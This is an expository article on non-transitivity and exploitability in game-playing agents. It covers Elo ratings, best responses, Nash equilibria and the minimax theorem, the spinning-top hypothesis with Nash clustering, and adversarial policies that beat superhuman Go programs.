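# Non-transitivity and exploitability of superhuman game-playing agents

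## What it means for one player to be stronger than another

No human can beat KataGo, an open-source program for the board game Go, in ordinary play without a handicap. But in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent that beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs.

Wins of this kind are non-transitive, meaning that A can beat B and B can beat C without A being able to beat C. This conflicts with the usual way of measuring game-playing programs. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) recount in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that, from the first checkers program to modern Go, researchers have mostly shown progress through matches against the strongest known players. This method relies on a single ranking in which whoever beats the champion ranks above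 everyone the champion has beaten. Researchers who study non-transitivity ask when such a ranking exists, while those who study exploitability ask how much a given player can lose to an opponent built specifically to beat it.

### Three meanings of "stronger"

In the simplest sense, player A is stronger than player B if A wins more than half of the games between them, counting each draw as half a win. League tables and ratings instead measure a player's average score against a pool of opponents. A player can also be called strong if even the opponent best suited to beating it gains little against it.

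Head-to-head and pool results from the same games can produce different winners. IEEE Spectrum's *Champions Declared in AI Poker Tournament* describes how the 2012 Annual Computer Poker Competition named two champions in two-player no-limit hold 'em, a form of poker in which players choose their own bet sizes. The University of Alberta's program Hyperborean never lost a one-on-one match and won under a rule that eliminated entrants step by step according to their losses. A program called Little.Rock won under the other rule, which counted chips won from the whole field, because it took a great deal from the weaker entrants, whose mistakes Hyperborean did not try to exploit.

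Lanctot and colleagues measured the average and worst-case results of 43 rock-paper-scissors programs, most of them from a tournament in the early 2000s. Every pair played matches of 1,000 rounds, and a program's worst case was its loss to whichever member of the pool beat it most heavily. Phasenbott won 232 points a match on average and Shofar only 152, but Phasenbott lost 112 points to its toughest opponent, while Shofar lost only 17 to its own. Which program is the better choice therefore depends on the opponents it will face. Greenberg had the best average, yet only five other programs did worse than it against every opponent. Lanctot and colleagues conclude that neither measure is generally enough on its own.

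### Strategies, transitivity and cycles

A strategy is a rule, possibly involving chance, for what to do in every situation of a game. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) uses a formal version in which a strategy assigns a probability to each legal move in each situation, and a situation includes only what the player can see (in poker, not the opponent's cards). A trained program with fixed settings is one strategy in this sense, and giving it more time to compute each move makes it a different strategy.

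In a two-player zero-sum game, such as chess, Go or two-player poker, whatever one player gains the other loses. Chance and randomised moves affect single games, so "beats" has to refer to averages. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, say that A beats B when A's probability of winning is above 0.5, and that the two tie when it is exactly 0.5. In games with draws, the expected score replaces the probability of winning.

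A set of players is transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. A cycle is a chain of players in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. In rock-paper-scissors, rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. This is the shortest possible cycle, and no ranking of the three can put each one above the one it beats. Bertrand and colleagues argue that real games lie on a spectrum between fully transitive games, which have no cycles, and fully cyclic games, in which one cycle includes every player.

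*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) uses a stricter definition, under which a game is transitive only if every player has a rating and the result of any pairing equals the difference between the two ratings. Any game that meets this definition is also transitive in the plainer sense, but not every game that is transitive in the plainer sense meets it, because A may beat B, B beat C and A beat C by margins that no set of ratings reproduces.

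Whether strength is transitive also depends on which players are compared. Someone who has only watched rock play paper would conclude that paper is the stronger player, because they have not seen scissors beat it. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that, in general, a player that looks dominated may belong to a cycle whose other members have not yet been found. A consistent ranking of the tested players is therefore weak evidence about how players nobody has built would fit into it.

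### Elo ratings

The commonest way to turn results into a ranking is the system Arpad Elo devised for chess. Each player has one number, R, and the difference between two numbers predicts the score. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, gives the formula for A's expected score against B as

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

If A's rating is 400 points higher, the exponent is −1 and E is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, so A should score about 91 points over 100 games. Chance's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* gives the same gap as odds of ten to one. The conversion table of the international chess federation, FIDE (2021), gives a slightly higher 0.92.

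After each game, a player's rating changes by a constant times the difference between the actual and the expected score. The constant is usually 16 or 32, according to *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023). With a constant of 32, a favourite who is 400 points ahead gains about 3 points for a win and loses about 29 for a defeat.

The Elo formula assumes more than transitivity, because the expected scores in two of three pairings determine the expected score in the third. Suppose A is rated 200 points above B, and B 200 above C. A should score about 0.76 against B, and B the same against C. Those are odds of roughly 3.16 to one, so the odds of A against C must be their product, ten to one. The formula therefore cannot represent a cycle. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) describes transitive skill as an assumption built into Elo ratings. If rock, paper and scissors play one another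 equally often, they end up with the same rating, and the formula predicts an even contest in all three pairings, even though the winner of each is certain.

Another weakness of a pool average is that it depends on who else entered. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows how repeated or similar opponents distort ratings. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and each player's scores are averaged over the whole pool, itself included. With one player of each kind, all three average zero. Adding a second copy of scissors raises rock to 0.25 and lowers paper to −0.25, even though no player has changed how it plays.

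### Best response, exploitability and Nash equilibrium

To find a player's worst case, hold its strategy fixed and look for the strategy that scores highest against it. That is the best response. Exploitability is how much more the best response wins than it could win against perfect play:

exploitability = (winnings of the best response) − (value of the game).

The value of a game is the average result when both sides play perfectly. It is zero in a game that treats both players alike, such as rock-paper-scissors.

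If a player chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%, an opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of the games, loses 30% and draws the rest, for an average gain of 0.1 per game. Always playing rock wins 30% and loses 30%, so it breaks even. Always playing scissors wins 30% and loses 40%, so it loses an average of 0.1 per game. Mixing the three moves can't do better than always playing paper, because the result of a mixture is a weighted average of these figures. Always playing paper is therefore the best response, and the biased player's exploitability is 0.1.

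This small example has the same structure as the Go puzzle. Constant paper beats the biased player, the biased player beats constant scissors by 0.1 a game, and constant scissors beats constant paper every time. Constant paper has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible, yet it beats an opponent whose exploitability is only 0.1. This is a general problem with best responses. Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) warn in *StratFormer* that a best response can be highly exploitable if the opponent doesn't play as expected.

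A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, playing each move a third of the time. Every move against such a player wins, draws and loses equally often, so an opponent can't exploit them. An equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability in every two-player zero-sum game. Balduzzi and colleagues treat equilibria, loosely, as a replacement for a best player in games that don't have one.

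An equilibrium player's safety can limit its winnings. Against someone who always plays rock, it breaks even on average, while constant paper wins every game. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* describes this forgone profit as a drawback of equilibrium play against a fixed, flawed opponent. The forgone profit can be large. In the pool that Lanctot and colleagues tested, a player choosing uniformly at random averaged zero points a match, while Greenberg averaged 288. Zero exploitability guarantees a minimum average result but doesn't determine how a player ranks in a pool.

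In small games, a computer can find the best response exactly. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) does this with linear programming, on the grounds that tests against a fixed set of opponents can reward brittle play. In larger games, the best response has to be approximated. *NashPG* (2025) trains a new opponent from scratch against the fixed strategy and uses that opponent's winnings to estimate what a best response would win. In such work, the trained opponent is called the adversary and its target is called the victim.

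Such estimates are lower bounds. If an adversary reliably wins some amount, the victim's exploitability is at least that much, but an adversary that fails may only have been a poor one. Lanctot and colleagues found larger losses when they searched beyond their pool of 43 programs. Each program's heaviest loss within the pool averaged 316 points a match, and the average rose to 420 when they trained learning algorithms against each program separately.

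### Self-play, search and the limits of "superhuman"

Most of the strongest game programs learn by self-play, in games against copies or earlier versions of themselves. In the basic form that Balduzzi and colleagues describe, training produces a new agent that beats the current one and replaces it, and the process repeats. This improves general strength if the game is transitive, meaning that an agent that beats the latest version also beats all the earlier ones. In a non-transitive game, self-play can cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, it moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, with each strategy beating the one before it.

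Many programs also search before they move. For each position, KataGo's neural network outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. Tree search uses both to explore continuations. Each step of the search, which Go programmers call a visit, starts by following moves through the tree of positions already examined. The program favours moves that have turned out well so far and moves that the network rates highly but the search has seldom tried. On the opponent's turns, it looks for the moves that are best for the opponent. When it reaches a position outside the tree, it adds the position, evaluates it and updates the average evaluations of the moves that led there. The program then picks its move according to how many visits each candidate received. Searching with more visits makes it play better. Search also drives training, since the network learns to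 imitate the moves that the search selects.

With enough training and search, programs reach superhuman play, meaning that they beat the best humans in ordinary matches. The label describes results against one pool of opponents, people who are trying to play well. The evidence for it is sometimes indirect. Wang and colleagues had no match between KataGo and a top professional, so they started from ELF OpenGo, an earlier program that had won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. They then used results between programs to estimate a rating of about 4,500 for KataGo with 512 visits per move, more than 600 points above the best human. The Elo formula predicts a score of about 0.97 for a 600-point lead. They note that the estimate assumes transitive ratings at high levels of play.

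Perfect play is a much stronger condition. A perfect player secures at least the game's theoretical value against every opponent, including ones that no human would think of imitating, and so has zero exploitability. Unlimited search would achieve this in Go, but no computer can come close to covering the game's roughly 10^172 possible states. Wang and colleagues therefore reasoned that KataGo had to have weaknesses. They could not say in advance how hard these would be to find, since self-play training tends to find and remove the easy ones.

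## What theory guarantees to a perfect player, and to a nearly perfect one

Two theorems establish what a perfect player is guaranteed. Zermelo's theorem covers games such as chess and Go, where both players see the whole position and chance plays no part. Von Neumann's theorem also covers games such as poker and rock-paper-scissors, where players hide cards or choices from each other.

### Zermelo's theorem

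Ernst Zermelo published his result in 1913, using chess as the example. Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, find a clear statement of the modern version in a paper by László Kalmár from the late 1920s. In every position, either one player can force a win, the other can, or each can avoid losing. A player who can force a win has a rule for doing so that depends only on the current position and works against every reply.

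Kalmár's method for finding the winning positions also explains why the result holds. It starts with the set of positions in which White has already won. It then repeatedly adds every position where White is to move and has at least one move into the set, and every position where Black is to move and has no move that stays out of it, until there are none left to add. White can force a win from exactly the positions in the finished set, because from any other position Black can always stay outside it. The same method finds the positions from which Black can force a win. In all remaining positions neither side can force a win, so each can at least draw.

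The theorem does not establish which kind of position a game starts from. Some writers credit Zermelo with proving that the first player can't lose, but Schwalbe and Walker show that this attribution is mistaken. A proof that a winning rule exists also doesn't help anyone find it. Forgó (2004), in *John von Neumann's Contribution to Modern Game Theory*, counts 421 positions in the chess tree after a single move by each side, and notes that nobody could draw the whole tree in practice.

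### The minimax theorem

Forgó explains von Neumann's theorem with a penalty kick. The kicker and the goalkeeper choose a direction at the same moment, and these invented figures give the goals scored from ten kicks:

| | Keeper goes right | Keeper stays in the middle | Keeper goes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick to the right | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Kick to the middle | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Kick to the left | 9 | 8 | 5 |

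A kicker who always shoots in the same direction can be sure of only 5 goals, because the keeper can learn to go that way. A keeper who always does the same thing can hold the kicker to 8 at best, by staying in the middle. Both can guarantee a better result by choosing at random. If either player goes right five times in twelve, left five times and to the middle twice, in an unpredictable order, the kicker averages about 7.17 goals whatever the other player does.

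The French mathematician Émile Borel had doubted that the gap always closes. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that it does in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies. Write u(x, y) for one player's average winnings when that player uses strategy x and the opponent uses y. Then

max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y) = v.

The highest payoff a player can guarantee equals the lowest payoff the opponent can hold them to, and this payoff, v, is the value of the game.

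Some games favour one side, so a fair match has the players swap sides. A perfect player averages at least v on one side and at least −v on the other, and therefore at least zero over the match. Brown and Sandholm (2019) state this guarantee in their work on poker: an equilibrium player who alternates sides can't lose on average, whatever the opponent does. When two perfect players meet, each averages at least zero and their results add up to zero, so they tie on average.

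A perfect player therefore cannot belong to a cycle, since every member of a cycle loses to another member. Perfect strategies are also interchangeable. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) states that if one side's strategy comes from one equilibrium and the other side's from another, the pair is also an equilibrium. A player can thus work out a perfect strategy without knowing which one the opponent has chosen.

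### One flaw in an otherwise perfect player

These guarantees don't extend to a player that is perfect almost everywhere. Suppose a chess program plays perfectly except in one position, where it makes a losing move, and ordinary opponents reach that position once in 10,000 games. If the program would otherwise score 0.9 against them, it loses at most one point per 10,000 games to the flaw. At worst, its score falls to 0.8999 and its Elo rating drops by about a fifth of a point. A test match of 1,000 games has a 90% chance of never reaching the position.

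The damage from the flaw is the probability of reaching the position multiplied by the cost of the mistake there. In a rating, that probability is whatever the pool happens to produce, here 1 in 10,000. A best response makes it as large as possible. If the program always plays the same move in the same position, the opponent's moves alone determine the course of the game. An opponent who repeats the moves that once led to the flaw will get there every time, and win every time. (If the flaw arises only when the program has White, this works in only half the games of a match.)

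Someone who has memorised this line but otherwise plays like a beginner beats the program, the program beats club players, and club players beat the beginner. One wrong move by the program in one position is enough to create this cycle, which could not include a perfect player.

### All-or-nothing and graded exploitability

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability* that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. When a program never varies its moves and chance plays no part, the best response to it produces one particular game. If chess is a draw with perfect play, that game is either a draw or a loss for the program, so its exploitability with a given colour is either zero or the maximum. A program with 1,000 flaws therefore remains maximally exploitable after 999 of them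 are repaired. Timbers and colleagues propose measuring instead how hard a program is to exploit, for example by how much training an adversary needs.

Randomness makes exploitability a matter of degree. A program that errs in the critical position only 1% of the time loses there only 1% of the time. But if an opponent can pose a new problem like this on each of 50 moves, the program will err at least once in about 40% of games.

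A poker player can't choose which cards are dealt, so an opponent can exploit a program's mistake with a rare hand only when that hand comes up. Suppose a program loses ten big blinds (the big blind is a compulsory bet that serves as a unit of stakes) by misplaying a situation that the cards allow once in 10,000 hands. The mistake then costs at most a thousandth of a big blind per hand on average, even against an opponent who knows about it.

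An approximate equilibrium is useful in poker because it limits a player's average losses. Timbers and colleagues define a strategy as within ε of equilibrium if its average result falls short of the game's value by at most ε against any opponent. If the players alternate sides, someone using such a strategy loses at most ε per hand on average, and researchers have calculated this figure for some poker programs. A group of players who all meet this standard may still contain a cycle, but none beats another by more than ε per hand on average.

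So players close to perfection are close to equal, provided that closeness is measured by their worst case. A high rating doesn't guarantee a small ε. The chess program with one flaw has an excellent rating, but the smallest ε that covers its worst case is a whole game.

### Why tests give only a lower bound

Exploitability is a maximum over every strategy the rules allow. Any test covers only some of those strategies, so its result is a lower bound on exploitability. Testing against more opponents can raise the estimate but never lower it.

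Even a match against a perfect opponent may not expose a player's weakness. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock ties on average with one who chooses uniformly at random. Brown and Sandholm use this example to explain why chess-style search fails when players hide information. A program that looks one move ahead and assumes an equilibrium opponent values rock, paper and scissors all at zero, so it may choose rock every time. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* likewise notes that search in the style of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, can't minimise exploitability in poker.

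To measure how much a trained adversary can miss, Timbers and colleagues compared the winnings of one that combined search with learning to exact calculations of exploitability. In Leduc poker, a miniature version of the game, it found 86% of the exploitability of a player who acts at random. In a simplified form of hold 'em, it found 69% of the exploitability of a player who always calls, while an older method built for poker found 99%. Against a random player in the same game, the new method found 99% and the older one 65%. Either method alone would have badly underestimated the exploitability of one of these hold 'em players.

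A complete failure to find an exploit is even harder to interpret. In chess, the adversary learned to beat a program saved after 50,000 training steps, but not versions saved after 100,000 or more. The later versions were not perfect, since the program could not beat the engine Stockfish above the fifth of its difficulty levels. Timbers and colleagues think the adversary never happened to win a first game, so it had no wins to learn from.

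### Safe play and winning play

The tie with constant rock is an extreme case of safe play that fails to win. In more complex games, Brown and Sandholm expect equilibrium play to win, because opponents make moves that are bad even against an equilibrium, but it may still win much less than it could. When Timbers and colleagues matched a strategy very close to equilibrium against a badly flawed trained agent, the strategy won 30% of the available winnings in Leduc poker and 87% in Liar's Dice, a bluffing game.

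To take the rest, a player must depart from equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm warn that, outside certain restricted methods, a player who does this can be exploited in turn, because the opponent can also change strategy at any moment. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, Jeary and Turrini (2023) develop restricted methods that keep a guaranteed minimum.

### Where the guarantee ends

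With a third player, equilibrium play is no longer safe. *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a voting game in which each of three players picks 0 or 1. If all three agree, nobody wins anything. Otherwise the two in the majority win half a point each and the third player loses one point. Everyone picking 0 is an equilibrium, and so is everyone picking 1. But a player who picks 0 while the other two pick 1 loses a point every time, even though all three are following equilibrium strategies. Equilibria are no longer interchangeable, so a player can't safely choose one without coordinating with the others.

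No other fixed strategy is safe in this game either. Tossing a coin, the most cautious choice, still loses half a point on average to two opponents who always pick 1. Ge and colleagues prove that in some games with more than two players, every fixed strategy can fall below an equal share, even if all the opponents play identically. In those games, a player needs a model of the opponents' play to secure an equal share.

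Coalitions can gain against an equilibrium because its definition only rules out gains by one player changing alone. If all three voters toss coins, they average zero and none of them can do better individually. But if two of them agree always to pick 1, they each gain an average of a quarter of a point per game at the expense of the third. *Learning in Multiagent Systems* describes the general weakness that an equilibrium is stable when one agent deviates, but two or more may do better by coordinating. The minimax theorem applies again if the partners are treated as a single player, but it then guarantees the third voter only minus half a point.

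A program can play well without a theoretical guarantee. Brown and Sandholm's Pluribus beat elite professionals at six-player poker, using methods that are proven to approach an equilibrium only in two-player zero-sum games. The evidence for its strength is therefore its record against the people it played.

The guarantee can fail even with two players if their payoffs don't add up to zero. *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) uses the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If neither does, both lose 10. In one equilibrium, each driver swerves 90% of the time and averages −0.1. If one driver switches to always going straight, that driver still averages −0.1, but the one still following the equilibrium drops to −1.9. In a zero-sum game, an opponent can only hurt a player by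 gaining the same amount. Always swerving would limit the loss to 1 but give up any chance of a gain.

The guarantee also covers only strategies that use the legal moves it was calculated for. In *Rock, Paper, Scissors, ... Dynamite* (Lohn, 2026), one player has an extra move, dynamite, which beats rock and paper but loses to scissors. This shifts the value of the game from zero to 1/9 in that player's favour. The other player can limit the average loss to 1/9 per game, partly by playing scissors four times in nine instead of three. A player who still chooses uniformly, which was perfect under the old rules, loses an average of 1/3 per game to an opponent who always plays dynamite.

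Lohn offers this as a model of new technologies, including AI, that give one competitor options the others lack. The same thing can happen without a rule change if a player doesn't know all the legal moves, because a strategy that is perfect in the game as that player understands it can lose to a move the player didn't know about. *Generalized Solution Concepts in Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (2007) analyses such games.

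## The spinning-top hypothesis: cycles are common in the middle and rare at the top

A player with a single flaw can belong to a cycle, but a perfect player cannot. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed a general answer to how often cycles occur among the players that people and training methods produce. They picture a game's strategies as filling a solid shaped like a spinning top. A strategy's height is its transitive strength, the part of its results that a single ranking can explain. The width at each height is the amount of cycling among strategies of that strength. The solid is widest somewhere in the middle and tapers towards the best play at the top and the worst at the bottom.

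Czarnecki and colleagues argue for this shape by considering what keeps people playing a game. The game has to reward practice, so that experienced players beat beginners, which gives it a strong transitive component. It also has to allow different styles, each good against some and bad against others, which produces cycles among players of similar skill. The researchers expect style to matter less as players improve, until skill decides most games at the highest level. If so, the strongest programs should come close to a single order of strength, and weak players that beat one of them should be rare.

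### Cycles made by agreement

Part of the spinning-top hypothesis has been proved, namely that long cycles exist in a very wide class of games. The proof relies on players using moves to send messages. For example, four Go programs could each always open in a different corner. The north-west program resigns if its opponent opens in the north-east. The north-east program resigns to the south-east one, the south-east to the south-west, and the south-west to the north-west. These four programs form a cycle that requires no knowledge of Go beyond where the corners are.

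The general version depends on how much the players can tell each other. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question, and n bits distinguish 2^n messages, so the choice of corner carries two bits. A game is n-bit communicative if each player can send the other n bits through their moves before the game reaches a point where a win or a loss has become impossible. In such a game, one can construct 2^n strategies with any pattern of wins and losses:

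1. Write a table that fixes who beats whom among the 2^n strategies.
2. Give each strategy its own n-bit code, which it spells out in its opening moves.
3. Once both players have sent their codes, each looks up the pair in the table.
4. A win and a loss are both still possible, so the two play a prearranged continuation that leads to the result in the table, with the intended loser cooperating.

If each strategy beats all lower-numbered ones, except that strategy 1 beats the last, then a single cycle includes every strategy.

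Tic-tac-toe is 5.58-bit communicative, which gives a cycle of nearly 50 strategies. For Go, Czarnecki and colleagues estimate at least 1,000 bits, which gives a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, a number with 302 digits. This bound is plausible because a player can fill 180 points, about half of a 19×19 board, in more than 2^1000 different orders and still resign afterwards. The cycle can have far more strategies than Go has board positions because a strategy specifies a move for every position, and changing the move in just one position makes a different strategy.

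The strategies in this proof identify themselves and then act out a prearranged result instead of trying to win. An anonymous reviewer of *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS objected that this construction works in almost any game where players move in turn, even one with random results, so it can't explain what makes a game interesting. NeurIPS published the review and the researchers' reply, in which they agreed that long cycles are only one property of the spinning-top shape and placed these cycles at low transitive strength.

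The same trick also works among otherwise excellent players. One could take a program that plays perfectly and make it resign when its opponent's opening moves spell out certain codes. Many such programs, each with its own code and its own list of codes to resign to, can form a long cycle if the game offers enough choices between equally good moves for them to spell their codes without weakening their play. Each program still plays perfectly against anyone who doesn't stumble on a code, so they would all rank at the top of an ordinary rating list. The rules of a game therefore don't by themselves prevent cycles at the upper levels. If cycles are rare there, it must be because of the strategies that people and training methods tend to produce.

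### Layers and clusters

To describe the whole shape, Czarnecki and colleagues define a layered game. Its strategies fall into layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. Strategies in the same layer may beat each other in circles. From the top down, the layers grow until the widest one and then shrink. Five strategies are enough for an example. Each row gives one strategy's results:

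| | against A | against B | against C | against D | against E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | wins | wins | wins | wins |
| B | loses | – | wins | loses | wins |
| C | loses | loses | – | wins | wins |
| D | loses | wins | loses | – | wins |
| E | loses | loses | loses | loses | – |

A beats everyone and E loses to everyone. Among the other three, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats B. The layers are {A}, {B, C, D} and {E}, so their sizes are one, three and one.

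Results from real games rarely divide this cleanly, because a single win by a lower-layer strategy over a higher-layer one breaks the division. Czarnecki and colleagues therefore use Nash clustering, which can sort any table of results. The method first finds a Nash equilibrium of the table, treating the choice of strategy as a single move. The strategies with positive probability in this equilibrium form the top cluster. The method then removes them, finds an equilibrium of what remains, and repeats until the table is empty.

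In the example, the equilibrium is to always choose A, so the top cluster is {A}. Without A, the equilibrium is to choose B, C and D a third of the time each, as in rock-paper-scissors. E loses every game, so its probability is zero. The second cluster is therefore {B, C, D}, and the last is {E}.

When a table has several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads probability most evenly across strategies, which is always unique. Strategies that only tie with one another can therefore form a large cluster, so a large cluster doesn't always indicate a cycle.

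The paper proves that the clusters are ordered, in the sense that the equilibrium mixture of a higher cluster never loses on average to any strategy in a lower one. All the lower strategies were still in the table when the method selected the higher cluster, so if one of them had beaten the mixture, the mixture would not have been an equilibrium. This order is weaker than the one in a layered game, because a single strategy in the higher cluster may still lose to one in a lower cluster.

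### Training against a population

The five strategies also show how self-play can stall. Suppose training starts from B and accepts any strategy that beats the current one. It may move to D, then C, then back to B, without ever reaching A. If each new strategy instead has to beat B, C and D, only A qualifies.

Another theorem in the paper generalises this. If the training opponents include every member of some Nash cluster, any strategy that beats all of them belongs to a higher cluster. Such a strategy would also beat the cluster's equilibrium mixture, which no strategy still in the table when the method selected that cluster could do. So the method must have removed it earlier, as part of a higher cluster.

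A full cluster is sufficient for progress, but it isn't always necessary. In the example, B and C are enough, because no strategy except A beats both. In games with huge clusters, no training run could include a full one, and Czarnecki and colleagues said in their reply to the reviewers that the required populations are much larger than those used in practice. They also simulated training with populations of different sizes in the games they sampled. Small populations cycled, and the cycling stopped once the population passed a certain size.

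A narrow top would make training easier as agents improve, because a strong agent would have fewer styles left to cover and so need fewer training partners. Agents that start out strong, for example because they imitate people or search ahead, could skip the wide middle. The same reviewer at NeurIPS found this idea fascinating and wanted to see it tested. If the upper levels are wider than they look, agents trained with few partners will keep weaknesses that none of those partners exploits.

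Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, tested the effect of more training opponents in Core War, a game in which small programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. They had a language model write and revise programs over many rounds, and each round's champion had to beat earlier champions. Training against up to ten earlier champions produced 77% fewer three-way cycles among the champions than training against only the latest one. In both set-ups, champions from later rounds did better against programs written by people, so even training against a single predecessor brought some general improvement.

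Other results cast doubt on the need for populations. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, ran more than 7,000 training runs and calculated exact exploitability in five large games with hidden information. Methods that train against populations of past strategies did no better than generic policy-gradient methods, which improve one strategy step by step. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives a condition that guarantees progress, but it suggests that training can often progress without meeting that condition. Researchers still cite the spinning-top paper as a reason to use populations. Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki (2026), for example, cite it in *Virtual Double Oracle* for a method that repeatedly adds a best response to a growing population.

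### The nine games

To look for the shape in real games, Czarnecki and colleagues collected about 1,000 agents per game. For eight board games, including tic-tac-toe, Hex, the maze game Quoridor and miniature Go, they used standard search programs. They varied how far or how long the programs searched to make some stronger than others, and varied the random seed so that programs with the same search settings could play differently. They removed duplicates. To fill the bottom of the range, they had some programs search for ways to lose. For the ninth game, the video game StarCraft II, they used a table of results between 900 agents from the training of DeepMind's AlphaStar.

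They then divided the agents in each game into Nash clusters and compared each cluster's size with the share of agents it beat. In all nine games, the clusters were small among the best and worst agents and larger in between. The largest clusters were nearer the top in some games and nearer the bottom in others.

The clearest exception was Blotto. In the version they tested, each player secretly divides ten units among five battlefields. Whoever has more units on a battlefield wins it, and whoever wins more battlefields wins the game. In this game the clusters kept growing with strength, so the widest part was at the top.

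Blotto has no single best plan, because every fixed plan loses to some other. For example, putting two units on every field loses to 4, 3, 3, 0, 0, which takes the first three fields. That plan loses to 0, 4, 4, 1, 1, which takes every field but the first. And 0, 4, 4, 1, 1 loses to the even split, which takes the first field and the last two. In general, an opponent can give up the field where a plan has the most units, which is always at least two, and use the units saved to outnumber the plan by one on at least two other fields while matching it on the rest. Safe play therefore requires choosing at random among many plans.

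Chess and Go don't have this problem, because Zermelo's theorem guarantees each side a fixed strategy that secures the game's value. Kuhn poker, a miniature game with three cards, lacked the spinning-top shape, as did some artificial games made by adding random noise to Elo ratings.

In Blotto, as in many contests outside recreational games, rivals commit resources without seeing each other's choices. One reviewer suggested that results from board games might not carry over to strategic interaction in general. The reply published by NeurIPS limited the claim to deep, competitive two-player games that people created for enjoyment, and accepted that the properties might not hold elsewhere.

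### Why the top might look narrow

In the same reply, the researchers acknowledge that they could not prove the exact shape, which is why they call it a hypothesis. Their evidence for the narrow top comes from their samples, and several things could produce that result even if strong play in general has cycles.

One possible explanation for the bell curve is chance. A reviewer asked whether a table of random results would produce the same shape. If a coin toss decided every pairing among 1,000 agents, most agents would beat about 500 others, and fewer would win far more or far less often. Chance can't be the whole explanation, though, because nearly all of those agents would beat between 450 and 550 others, and none would beat almost everyone, as a deep-searching program does in a small game.

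In an appendix, Czarnecki and colleagues show that randomly generated games with both a transitive and a cyclic component can have the spinning-top shape. If most agents are of middling strength, many of them are nearly equal, and small quirks in how two styles interact decide who wins. The few agents near the top are further apart in strength, so these quirks seldom overturn the order. The top would then look narrow partly because it holds few agents, and sampling more strong ones could widen it.

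Results from the small board games are also poor evidence about programs that are superhuman but flawed. A program that can search tic-tac-toe to the end plays it perfectly, and perfect players don't form cycles, so a sample that reaches this level must have no cycles at the top, whatever happens just below it. No sample from full-sized Go can reach perfect play.

Agents may also form a hierarchy because they resemble one another. Cebra and Strang (2024), in *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors*, describe each competitor by a list of traits and let f(x, y) stand for the advantage of x over y. If small changes in the traits only ever cause small changes in the advantage, then among competitors close to some typical one

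f(x, y) ≈ r(x) − r(y) + a small remainder,

where r works like a rating and only the remainder can produce cycles. As the competitors become more alike, the remainder shrinks faster than the differences in rating. When the spread in traits halves, the squared size of the rating part falls to about a quarter and that of the cyclic part to a sixteenth or less. In one of their simulations, a population began with purely cyclic results and evolved towards similar traits. By the end, the cyclic share had dropped to 6%.

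This would explain why successive versions of one program, or programs that differ only in search depth, often line up neatly. It does not explain hierarchy among very different competitors, or in games where a small change in play can reverse the result, as one move can in Go. Cycles can also survive at the top, because at some equilibria no small change in traits brings an advantage, so the differences in rating shrink as fast as the cyclic part. Cebra and Strang give Go as an example of how the choice of players can hide cycles. People regarded it as highly transitive until researchers trained adversaries against its best programs. Others found cycles in Go by training agents to be diverse as well as strong.

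Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, raised a related objection that the original samples consisted entirely of artificial agents, which may play differently from people. They also found the spinning-top shape in records of human chess, and *JiangJun* (2023) reports it for human games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess. These records broaden the range of players sampled, but people playing ordinary games are not looking for one particular opponent's flaw.

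### Could the samples have contained an adversary?

A single specialist can greatly change the clusters. If we add a sixth strategy, F, to the earlier example, and F beats A but loses to everyone else, the equilibrium assigns probability 1/3 to each of A and F and 1/9 to each of B, C and D. The top cluster grows from {A} to {A, B, C, D, F}, leaving only E below it. The original five strategies play as before, so the top was narrow only because the table didn't include F.

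The Go adversary that Wang and colleagues trained against KataGo has the same profile as F. One of the researchers, a Go novice, played its strongest version twice and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points. A ranking by general strength would place the adversary near the bottom, far below KataGo, which it defeats.

The sampling in the eight board games was a poor way to find such a player. The search programs looked for moves that are good against a competent opponent, or for moves that lose. None of them trained against one chosen opponent, so changing the depth or the seed could produce a specialist only by accident. If one in a million of the strategies generated this way beat the strongest program, a sample of 1,000 would have about a 0.1% chance of including one, so the absence of specialists from the sample is almost no evidence that they don't exist.

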